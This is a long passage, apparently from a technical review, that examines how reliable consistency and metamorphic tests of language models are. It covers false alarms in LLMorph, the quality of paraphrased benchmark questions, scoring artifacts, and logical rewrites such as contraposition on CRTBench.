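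To compare free-text answers, LLMorph uses a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. By default, two answers count as equivalent at a similarity of 0.8 and as different at 0.4, according to *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a paper on the program itself. The researchers read preliminary results and chose limits that kept 75% of the real errors in that sample, accepting that they would miss the rest in order to reduce false alarms.

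### What the audit found

Three researchers divided a sample of the violations among themselves. A web page showed them each pair of texts and answers with the differences highlighted, and they judged whether the model had made a mistake. They found a mistake in 62% of the cases.

The paper illustrates a real error with an inference question. GPT-4 correctly answered that a statement about a man performing did not follow from the description, since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that the statement did follow.

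The other 38% were false alarms, which the researchers sorted by cause.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The rewrite changed too much | "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" |
| The rewrite changed too little | A rule expected a different answer, but the right answer was still the same |
| The comparison missed two ways of saying "unknown" | "Unknown" and a sentence saying that the passage does not give the answer |
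| The comparison allowed only one correct relation | Charles II is both the "son" and the "successor" of Charles I |
| The similarity score was wrong in some other way | Two answers meant the same but got a low score |
| The rule made no sense for the text | A single case, from a rule about changing the tense |
| Other | The model returned an empty answer |

Bad rewrites were the most common reason that a reported violation wasn't real. A model that does not know what an "apitpul" is can reasonably say so, even if many readers would guess the intended word. Some garbled rewrites probably caused no violation, because the models answered a few badly garbled questions surprisingly well. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the datasets in training.

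Comparison errors were most common in question answering and relation extraction. Unrecognized "unknown" answers caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering, and multiple correct relations caused 24% of those in relation extraction. Inference had no comparison errors because its three possible answers are fixed labels, and sentiment scores were also easy to compare.

The same kind of rewrite can also be valid for one task and invalid for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings hardly changes the answer, but a film review that says "superb" instead of "great" may deserve a higher sentiment score. Validity also depends on the scoring scale. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give an example in which "good" becomes "excellent" and the label should stay the same. This check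 is valid if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but a model that gives decimal scores should probably rate the second text higher.

In *LLMORPH*, false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. Inserting words and changing capital letters gave reliable results on several tasks.

Some of the rules that did well in the audit are conventions rather than hard constraints. The researchers recommend three rules because they produced many violations and few false alarms. One of these requires a text to get a stronger sentiment score when its nouns and adjectives are in capitals. People use capitals for emphasis, but a model that gives "great" and "GREAT" the same score has not contradicted itself. The researchers blamed a rule itself for only one false alarm, so they evidently accepted conventions like this one. Under the stricter standard of a sound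 check, fewer than 62% of the violations would prove an error.

### What the 62% describes

The paper gives the number of inspected violations as 937 in its introduction and 967 in its results. The sampling method allows at most 972, because the researchers tested 108 combinations of rule and task on three models each and drew three violations at random from each result. Both reported numbers are lower, probably because some rules produced fewer than three violations in some tests.

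This method kept a few rules with many violations from dominating the audit, but 62% is therefore not the rate among all 99,000 violations. For example, under one rule, deleting the keywords from a text should change the answer. That rule produced about 9,000 violations, or 9% of the total, but the audit could include no more than 36 of them, which is less than 4% of the audit. The rule about two implied statements produced at most 15 violations, and the audit could include nine.

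How much this matters depends on whether rules that produce many violations are more or less reliable than others. Suppose one rule produces 10,000 violations, of which 90% are real, and another produces 100, of which 30% are real. An audit that inspects equal numbers from each will find that about 60% are real, but the rate among all 10,100 is 89%. If the first rule were the less reliable one, the audit would overstate the rate instead. For the same reason, multiplying 18% by 62% does not show that the models made provable errors in 11% of tests.

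The results for a single rule are also imprecise. Three violations per model can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and even a rule that applies to all four tasks has at most 36 inspected cases.

### Running the same test ten times

Language models often vary their answers, so a violation might disappear on a second attempt. The researchers therefore ran every violated test nine more times with the same pairs of texts. The table shows how often violations occurred in all ten runs.

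| Group of violations | Recurred in all ten runs |
|---|---|
| All 99,000 violations | 28% |
| Inspected: real errors | 21% |
| Inspected: all false alarms | 23% |
| Inspected: false alarms from bad rewrites | 46% |
| Inspected: false alarms from comparison errors | 0% to 11%, depending on the type |

Of 100 inspected violations, 62 were real and 38 were false. If a tester tried to remove false alarms by keeping only the violations that recur every time, about 13 of the real ones and 9 of the false ones would remain. The share of real errors would fall slightly, to about 60%, and the tester would lose four-fifths of the real errors.

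False alarms caused by bad rewrites tend to recur when the test is repeated, because the rewritten text is the same in every run. If the rewrite has changed the correct answer, a model that answers both versions correctly in all ten runs will break the rule in all ten. A more reliable model would therefore produce this kind of false alarm more consistently. Comparison errors can vary between runs because they depend on how the model phrases its answer. None of the false alarms about "unknown" answers recurred in all ten runs, and 22% of them occurred only in the original run.

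Zheng and colleagues recommend repeated runs and tests of statistical significance for models whose answers vary, but neither removes violations caused by bad rewrites.

The rerun also confirms that the inspected sample differs from the violations as a whole. In the sample, real errors recurred 21% of the time and false alarms 23%, so any mixture of the two should recur at a rate between those figures. The rate for all violations was 28%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

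### Comparing the checks with known answers

Since the datasets included correct answers, the researchers could see whether the checks flagged the same cases as ordinary grading. They graded only the model's answer to the original text, because the rewritten texts had no answer key. The percentages are rounded.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check passed | 53% | 27% |
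| Check failed | 11% | 10% |

In roughly 27% of tests, the check passed even though the original answer was wrong. The researchers point out that when a model gets a question wrong, it often gets the rewritten version wrong in a similar way.

Relation extraction inflates this figure. Its dataset lists several correct relations for many pairs, but the researchers picked one at random as the answer key. A model that answered "son" would be marked wrong if the key was "successor". Under this scoring, 87% of the original answers counted as wrong. Without relation extraction, the share of tests in which a wrong answer passed the check falls to about 21%.

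On the other three tasks, too, a violation gave almost no indication that the original answer was wrong. Weighted by the number of tests, the published rates show that the checks failed in about 18% of cases where the original answer was wrong and about 17% of cases where it was right. A valid violation still proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

The researchers are most interested in the 11% of tests where the check failed but the original answer was right. They say the checks found faults there that the labels had missed, "at zero human cost". In many of these cases, the model probably did answer the rewritten text incorrectly. But the group also includes false alarms, and separating them from the real errors takes human work.

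### False alarms in earlier tests

Researchers tested translation programs and other language software with similar rules before large language models took over these tasks. Cho and colleagues collected false-alarm rates from 15 such studies, most of which reported a range of rates for different settings.

| Task | Studies | False-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% to 57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0% to 38% |
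| Finding names in a text | 1 | 2% to 20% |
| Working out which words refer to the same thing | 1 | 0% |
| Several tasks | 1 | 2% to 8% |

They conclude that their results are comparable to those of earlier studies and that large language models do not make the problem substantially worse. Terragni repeats this conclusion in the 2026 column. But the study's average false alarm rate of 38% is higher than the worst result in 11 of the 15 earlier studies. This is not strong evidence that the problem has worsened, because the studies counted false alarms in different ways.

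Studies differ in what they count as a real error. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) replaced one word in a sentence and reported a problem if the grammatical structure of the translation changed too much. A report counted as correct if the original translation or any of up to three altered ones contained an error. For Bing's translator, accuracy rose from 70% to 78% when the researchers considered three altered sentences instead of one, although the test itself was the same. The error also did not have to cause the change in structure, so a report could count as correct even if the violation itself did not prove that a translation was wrong.

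*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) found that a looser threshold produces more reports of problems, but more of them are false. In a comparison of translation tests in *SemMT* (2020), the most precise method was right 56.5% of the time but identified only 16 issues, while SemMT's own method reported 166. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) improved this trade-off by matching corresponding parts of two translations before comparing them. This raised a combined score for precision and completeness by an average of 29.9%, though 30% to 43% of its reports were still false alarms.

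The results can also depend on who runs the evaluation. QAQA, a program that tests question-answering software, had a false-alarm rate of only 2% to 3% in its creators' study. *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation* (2025) presents a newer method whose share of reported errors that were real was 45.17% higher than QAQA's. Since no share can exceed 100%, at most 69% of the errors QAQA reported in this comparison were real, so its false-alarm rate was at least 31%. The choice of software and questions may explain part of the difference, but each team also had an interest in showing that its own method worked well.

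Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, took 500 errors reported by four testing methods that replace words and had three crowd workers answer each question about them. Based on their answers, 44% of the reported errors were false alarms. One method changed a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in when it is "100% charged" into one about a phone that is "100% indicted".

The workers thought that 71% of the rewrites had changed the meaning, while 44% caused false alarms. A change in meaning does not always change the right answer. For example, changing "I enjoyed the film at the cinema" to "I enjoyed the film at home" leaves the review just as positive, so the pair is still a valid test of sentiment analysis. It would be an invalid test if the question were where the person saw the film. An automatic filter reduced the false alarms to 26%.

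Rewriting sentences in a more restricted way can keep false alarms rare. In *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023) reduced each sentence to its grammatical core and then put the optional parts back one at a time. For example, they added the date back to "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire", and then the detail that the fire had started in a kitchen. They also swapped some optional parts for alternatives, but never had a model rewrite a whole sentence freely. Between 92.7% and 97.5% of the reported errors were real, depending on the task. But the test sentences are less varied, because the core of each sentence always stays the same.

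### Validating rules and validating rewrites

Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies on language models and metamorphic testing. They describe the model-written rewrites for LLMorph as grammatically correct and "semantically valid", but bad rewrites were the largest class of false alarms in the audit. Language models have made it much easier to produce rules and rewritten texts, and Zheng and colleagues also warn that checking whether these are valid may become the new bottleneck. In one study they reviewed, ChatGPT proposed rules for nine programs, and many of the rules were vague, unjustified or wrong.

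The survey suggests four remedies:

- Experts review the rules.
- Testers compare the rules with specifications and existing tests.
- Several models criticize each other's proposals.
- Each rule gets an estimate of how likely it is to be valid.

These measures would help with rules that are false in general, but they would have prevented few of the false alarms in the audit. "A misspelling should not change the answer" is a sensible rule that an expert would probably approve, but applying it still produced "apitpul", so someone has to check the individual rewrites too.

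LLMorph partly addresses the problem by letting users attach conditions, called verifications, that the texts and answers must meet for a rule to apply. The program records whether each test met them. A condition can easily check that a text has at least two sentences before the program shuffles them, but one that confirms a paraphrase has kept its meaning is much harder to write. Cho and colleagues consider flawless rewrites and comparisons unrealistic. They propose estimating the quality of each one and inspecting the most credible violations first, for instance by prioritizing reliable rules and answers with extreme similarity scores.

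Terragni also recommends a use that does not require separating real violations from false alarms. Developers can run the same rules whenever they change a model or a prompt, and investigate if the violation rate rises. This works best if the false alarms stay roughly constant, but LLMorph's default settings can prevent that because the model under test also rewrites the input texts. Switching models then changes the test too, and a lower violation rate could simply mean that the new model writes better paraphrases. Developers can avoid this problem by saving the rewritten texts and reusing them for both models.

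## Reworded benchmark questions: filters, judges and human annotators

Cho and colleagues did not formally validate LLMorph's rewrites, and bad rewrites were the largest source of false alarms. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran every paraphrase through three automatic filters before using it. They tested 13 models, all since surpassed, on samples from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). These benchmarks have known answers, so they could measure both accuracy and consistency.

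OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each prompt specified either a type of change (such as reordering clauses, using synonyms or switching between active and passive voice) or a tone (such as formal, casual or supportive).

### What the filters can catch

Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, measured against the shorter text. This removes near-copies but does not ensure that the remaining paraphrases keep the original meaning. If a paraphrase of "How many people died in the 1906 San Francisco earthquake?" only replaces "died" with "were hurt", it keeps nine of the original's ten words, so the filter discards it. But "What number of people did San Francisco's 1906 quake injure?" contains the same error and passes the filter because more of the wording has changed.

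GPT-4.1-mini was then asked to judge, with only a yes or no, whether the two questions in each remaining pair had the same meaning, made the same assumptions and could be answered the same way. A capable model can spot a lost condition or a changed date this way. But GPT-4.1-mini was checking its own work, as GPT-4o did in Paleka and colleagues' test, and may have missed its own mistakes. Such mistakes matter more when testers reward paraphrases for causing failures, as Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *Hallucination-R1*.

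Finally, a small model trained to recognize entailment scored each pair in both directions, and both scores had to reach 0.75. This filter catches many paraphrases that add or drop a detail. It suits statements better than questions, because questions are neither true nor false. A long word problem can also score high even if the paraphrase changes what a number refers to. For example, "Tom buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils" means 36 pencils, but "Tom buys 12 pencils in 3 boxes" most naturally means 12.

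*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which requires a paraphrased math problem to contain exactly the same numbers as the original. Faghih and colleagues do not describe such a check. It would catch a 12 that became a 15, but not the mistake about the pencils.

### What people thought of the paraphrases

Five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the filters on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues take this as confirmation that the paraphrases that passed the filters kept their meaning. If the agreement rates cover only those paraphrases, as this interpretation implies, the annotators rejected 2% to 8% of them.

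Those error rates are low for a single paraphrase, but each GSM8K question had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of paraphrases are invalid and spread at random, about 49% of the questions have at least one invalid paraphrase. The share is lower if invalid paraphrases cluster on a few confusing problems, and some of them may leave the answer unchanged.

The study does not report how often the annotators agreed, and a yes-or-no question leaves a lot to their judgment. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives its validators a list of changes that alter meaning, including flipped negations, changed numbers, reversed comparisons, and swapped subjects and objects.

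A paraphrase can preserve an answer option's meaning and still not fit the question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) includes a question about which two terms people use to describe weather. A model reworded one option, "wind direction and amount of erosion", as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the question asked for two terms.

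In Faghih and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, vetted them, helped to grade the answers to the factual questions and was one of the models tested. Its own wording may have been easier for it than for the other models. On GSM8K, its answer to the original question matched its majority answer more often than any other model's did, but its average accuracy fell by 5.3 points, more than GPT-4.1's. These results show no clear advantage, though a different writer and judge would have made them easier to interpret.

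### Stable averages, unstable answers

Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3, but results on individual questions changed much more often. Faghih and colleagues count a mismatch when a model's result on the original wording differs from its most common result across the paraphrases. In the main results, for which the Qwen-3 models answered without reasoning at length, the highest mismatch rate was 23.3%. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, had this rate on MATH-500, where its result switched between right and wrong on 30 of 129 questions. With reasoning turned on, the same model had a mismatch rate of 28.4% on SimpleQA.

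Accuracy can stay the same while answers change, because gains and losses can cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions right both in the original wording and by majority vote, but its mismatch rate was 23.1%. On the factual benchmarks, however, a model can also produce a mismatch by answering wrongly in one case and declining to answer in the other, which is not a contradiction. The published rates imply that correctness changed for only about 11% of this model's TruthfulQA questions. On SimpleQA, its mismatch rate was 21.8%, but correctness changed for only about 1% of questions.

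The main results also show how often a model's results differed within a set of paraphrases. The highest rate was 47.6%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, compared with 15% for GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark. The appendix implies about 65% and 26% instead, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. This measure is very sensitive to bad paraphrases, because a single one can make a whole set inconsistent.

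### Brittle models or defective paraphrases?

On GSM8K, accuracy averaged over the paraphrases fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for every model, strong or weak. The last two columns show the mismatch rate with the original filters alone and with GPT-5 also required to approve each paraphrase.

| Model | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | Majority vote | Mismatch | Mismatch with GPT-5 as second judge |
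|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.9% | 89.6% | 93.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.2% | 93.2% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 77.3% | 82.1% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 18.8% |

Faghih and colleagues attribute the fall to brittle models, but defective paraphrases would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model never makes a mistake, but one of the nine wordings of each question has a different correct answer. The model answers that wording correctly and is marked wrong, so its average drops to 89% while its majority vote stays at 100%. A brittle model that gets one valid wording of each question wrong would have the same two scores, so the recovery under majority voting doesn't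 show which explanation is right.

Scores fell by similar amounts across models, which suggests that defective paraphrases, rather than brittleness, caused the fall. A defective paraphrase lowers the score of every model that would have solved the original question, whereas brittleness should affect weak models more. If the 7.6% of GSM8K paraphrases that people rejected all had a different answer from the original, a model with 94% accuracy would lose about seven points. Defects could therefore explain the whole fall for the strong models if most of the rejected paraphrases changed the answer. Letting the Qwen-3 models reason at length made them more accurate, but their scores were still 4.3 to 5.6 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals.

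The MATH-500 results may also point to bad paraphrases. In reasoning mode, the four larger Qwen-3 models tested got at least 99% of the original questions right. According to the published rates, each then lost three questions by majority vote. The paper does not identify these questions, but if all four models lost the same three, bad paraphrases would be a more likely cause than independent errors by the models.

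Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, provide a comparison with variants that people checked and corrected. They had models rewrite 130 high-school competition problems with new names, settings and variables but the same numbers and answers. GPT-5 lost only 0.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2, while one small model lost 11.5. Both studies tested the same six sizes of Qwen-3:

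| Qwen-3 model | GSM8K, automatic filters | *MathRobust-LV*, corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −4.4 | +3.2 |
| 1.7B | −5.7 | −2.2 |
| 4B | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| 8B | −6.3 | +1.8 |
| 14B | −5.6 | −1.7 |
| 32B | −5.4 | −4.4 |

Scores fell by an average of 5.4 points on GSM8K and 1.4 points on the corrected problems. This difference fits the defect explanation, although the problems differ in difficulty and chance alone could move scores on 130 problems by a few points.

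Correcting problems by hand does not guarantee that they are valid either. In Kirtane and colleagues' main example, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x additional dogs or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali. This gives (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), so x = 5. In the variant, Alice has 16 rare first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she acquired 4y additional first editions or if he gave her y signed copies.

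But receiving signed copies doesn't give Alice more first editions, unless those copies are also first editions. Read literally, the variant gives (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), so y = 8. The answer key gives 5, so a model that solves the problem as written is marked wrong. A check for matching numbers would not detect the change.

### What the stricter filters changed

Adding GPT-5 as a second judge raised agreement with the human annotators on GSM8K from 92.4% to about 97.7% and cut the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 7.3. The mismatch rate fell by about a third for GPT-4.1 and by half for GPT-4.1-mini, hardly changed for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 8B, and rose slightly for Qwen-3 0.6B. Using GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge instead left only 4.4 paraphrases per question, but reduced GPT-4.1's mismatch rate only to 2.7%.

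Faghih and colleagues conclude that invalid paraphrases cannot explain the inconsistencies. The evidence supports this for the weak models, whose mismatch rates stayed high under both stricter filters. The strong models had few mismatches to begin with, and a large share of them disappeared. GPT-4.1's rate fell by the equivalent of about 11 questions out of 970, so chance and the smaller number of paraphrases may have contributed. The most direct test would be whether average accuracy recovers under the stricter filters, but the paper shows this only in graphs, without giving the numbers.

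Some of the strong models' inconsistency is probably real too. By majority vote, GPT-4.1 got about 17 GSM8K questions wrong after rewording that it had originally answered correctly, but it also got about 13 right that it had originally answered incorrectly. A defective paraphrase would rarely lead a model to the official answer by accident, although a good one might clarify a confusing original. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found that formatting changes such as padding, which does not change the meaning of a problem, substantially affected a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K results.

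The weak models are therefore clearly brittle, but defective paraphrases probably explain much of the strong models' fall in average accuracy on GSM8K. To check this, someone could read the paraphrases that several strong models got wrong and compare the models' answers. If the models all gave the same "wrong" number, the paraphrase had probably changed the problem.

### Which kinds of rewording go wrong

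In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people annotate 4,452 paraphrases of short scenes from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the paraphrases with AUGMENT, a program that tells a model exactly what kind of change to make. The study did not test either model on the benchmark afterwards.

A paraphrase was valid if it followed the instructions, sounded natural and kept the meaning. Two annotators judged each one and a third broke ties. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Precision is the share of paraphrases the automatic filters accepted that annotators also judged valid, and recall is the share of valid paraphrases that the filters accepted.

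| Change | Valid: ChatGPT | Valid: DeepSeek | Kappa: ChatGPT / DeepSeek | Filter precision | Filter recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92% | 89% | 0.79 / 0.75 | 93% | 90% |
| Prepositions | 82% | 65% | 0.76 / 0.92 | 89% | 91% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 0.23 / 0.16 | 67% | 91% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 0.45 / 0.59 | 83% | 76% |
| Active or passive voice | 33% | 39% | 0.51 / 0.33 | 43% | 72% |

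Most invalid paraphrases sounded unnatural or broke an instruction, but these faults do not make a consistency check unsound. The share of paraphrases that annotators rejected for changing the meaning ranged from zero for ChatGPT's African American English to about 21% for its changes of voice. For DeepSeek's synonyms, it was 20%. Faghih and colleagues included both kinds of edit among those they suggested in their prompts.

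Some of the errors are easy to overlook. DeepSeek turned an engineering candidate "for a software company" into one "from a software company". In another scene, two people who had "missed a lot of work" became people who had "avoided" it. One annotator accepted the rewording, and the other rejected it because the meaning had changed. The change matters in a test for stereotypes because "avoided" suggests that the two people were to blame.

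The filters barely helped with the hardest types. For synonyms, their precision was 67%, no better than accepting every paraphrase, since people had judged 62% to 77% of them valid. Even these results may overstate how well the filters work, because the researchers chose the filters' thresholds to match the same human judgments. The filters also rejected valid paraphrases whose wording was too unusual, such as one that described a heated argument as a dispute "turning quite fiery".

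In AUGMENT, changing the voice of abstract algebra questions cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B by nearly 12% relative to the original wording. Chataigner and colleagues present this as a weakness that ordinary paraphrasing would hide. But voice changes were the type that the models handled worst and the filters vetted worst, so someone would have to read the reworded questions before attributing the drop to Gemma.

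### Rankings can survive bad paraphrases

Defective questions matter less if the aim is to compare models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models. On average, models changed their answer between wordings for 15% to 30% of questions. Most scores fell on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved.

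The rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than about 5% of the pairs of models changed places. This result holds whether the models are brittle or the paraphrases are bad, because a loss that affects all models about equally does not change their order. But average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so many pairs were too far apart to change places. High overall agreement therefore does not guarantee that two closely matched models will keep their order.

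Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases only indirectly and left manual checks to future work. They argue that the paraphrases introduce meaningful variety because models gave more distinct answers as more wordings were added. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and invalid paraphrases would increase it too. They also point out that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and fifth paraphrases. This shows that the two sets were about equally hard, but that could also be true if both contained the same number of errors.

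The prompt included an instruction for GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which may have caused errors throughout HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks. In HellaSwag, models choose the best continuation of a text. If the text ends mid-sentence and the paraphrase completes the sentence, the correct continuation may no longer fit.

Consistent models were again not always accurate. Six models had nearly identical scores, averaging about 24%, as they would if they gave the same option number every time. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79).

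### When the scoring is to blame

A model can also appear inconsistent because the scorer misreads its answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions around each question, leaving the questions unchanged. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they first scored Google's Gemma 2 by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model read Gemma's written answers and compared them with the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

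Model rankings also became more stable. Across the 12 versions, the average rank correlation among four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. Their conclusion raises a serious concern about studies like the one by Lunardi and colleagues, which took the most probable next token as the answer.

It is a less likely explanation for the fall on GSM8K, because Faghih and colleagues treated different forms of the same number, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as equal. Hua and colleagues themselves found that this kind of scoring worked about as well as a model judge on math problems. Model judges also have weaknesses. In a test with ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions changed some of its majority verdicts.

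Here too, individual answers can change while the averages stay stable. Human graders checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 versions of the instructions. Hua and colleagues count this as high agreement, but the other 27% show the kind of instability that Faghih and colleagues warn about. On the math problems, GPT-4.1-mini's results changed for 16 of the 50 questions. The wording of the problems stayed the same, so faulty paraphrases of them cannot have caused these changes, though some instructions may have encouraged more careful work than others.

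## Logical rewrites: contraposition, negation and quantifiers

Testers can rewrite a statement using the rules of formal logic instead of paraphrasing it freely. These rules specify which changes preserve the statement's truth, but they apply to formulas, and testers usually question language models in English.

### An early test with pairs of sentences

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies models that read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One of its rules is that contradiction is symmetric, so if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. A tester can check this by swapping the sentences, without rewriting either one.

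The researchers ran this check on 100,000 pairs of image captions for which they had no correct answers. BERT, a 2018 language model they had trained for the task, broke the rule on about 19% of the pairs. Many of the others passed trivially because BERT predicted no contradiction in either order. Of the pairs for which it predicted a contradiction in at least one order, about 60% had that prediction in only one.

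"A man is asleep" contradicts "A woman is running" only if the captions describe the same scene. A model may reasonably treat them as describing the same scene or different ones, but it has to make the same choice whichever caption comes first. The check is therefore sound even for pairs whose correct label is open to dispute.

Li and colleagues also trained models to follow the rule by adding a penalty of |ln c(A, B) − ln c(B, A)|, where c is the probability the model assigns to a contradiction. Probabilities of 90% and 30% give a penalty of ln 3, or about 1.1. Models trained with such penalties on 1% of the labeled examples became much more consistent than ordinary models trained on all of them.

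### Four rewrites and where English resists them

| Rewrite | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | "If P, then Q" = "if not Q, then not P" | If it is raining, the ground is wet. → If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. |
| Double negation | P = not not P | Cats are mammals. → It is not the case that cats are not mammals. |
| De Morgan's laws | "Not (P and Q)" = "not P or not Q" | It is false that the door and the window are both shut. → The door is not shut or the window is not shut. |
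| Quantifier rewriting | "Not all A are B" = "some A are not B" | Not every guest has arrived. → Some guest has not arrived. |

De Morgan's laws also include the reverse case, in which "not (P or Q)" becomes "not P and not Q".

The rules are exact, but English sentences do not always have the logical form they seem to have. A host might say, "If you're hungry, there is soup on the stove." The contrapositive is "If there is no soup on the stove, you're not hungry," which is absurd because the soup is there whether or not the guest is hungry. Most people also accept "Birds can fly" despite penguins, but would reject "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird." Contraposition is safe only if the original sentence states a rule without exceptions.

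### Results on CRTBench

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CRTBench from such rewrites. It has 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewrites. Besides the four operations above, they used a "negation flip", which normally reverses the correct answer, and a change to the passive voice as a control. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

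In the table, "high effort" means a setting that makes the model reason at length before it answers. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

| Model | Base questions right | All five right | Contra-position | Double negation | Quantifier rewriting | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 70.0% | 98.0% |
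| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 91.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 83.1% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the most trouble with contraposition and double negation. De Morgan's laws caused almost no failures in any model. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which tested 18 models on 493 sets of related questions, also found that models accept a conditional and then deny its contrapositive. Other tests have become too easy. The best models already exceed 95% accuracy on earlier benchmarks of logical consistency, according to *LogiConBench*.

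### Five right answers or none

Gu and Chen call the share of families with five correct answers "family consistency", but a model can be perfectly consistent and score zero. For example, if a model answered all five questions about cats as if cats were not mammals, its answers would fit together, but the family would count as inconsistent.

The score also cannot exceed accuracy on the base questions, because a family passes only if the base answer is right. It falls quickly as errors accumulate. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, with errors spread at random, would get all five right in only 59% of families (0.9⁵). GPT-5.4-mini's results imply that it answered about 90% of all 1,750 questions correctly, so the contrast between 98.9% and 60.3% partly reflects how much harder the rewrites were than the base questions.

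Most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures were still contradictions, if the rewrites are valid. It failed 139 families but got only four base questions wrong, so in at least 135 families it answered the base question correctly and a rewrite incorrectly.

The percentages for individual rewrites seem to show how often the model's answers to the base question and the rewrite agreed, whether or not they were correct. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which both answers were correct. Every family includes double negation, so by that definition its score could not exceed the share of base questions answered correctly. But GPT-5.4 with high effort scored 95.4% on double negation and answered only 92.9% of the base questions correctly.

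### What the printed examples test

Gu and Chen reviewed all the base questions by hand, then checked the rewrites and corrected awkward wording and wrong labels. They describe this process as internal quality control and did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed. The three families they print show what such a review can miss.

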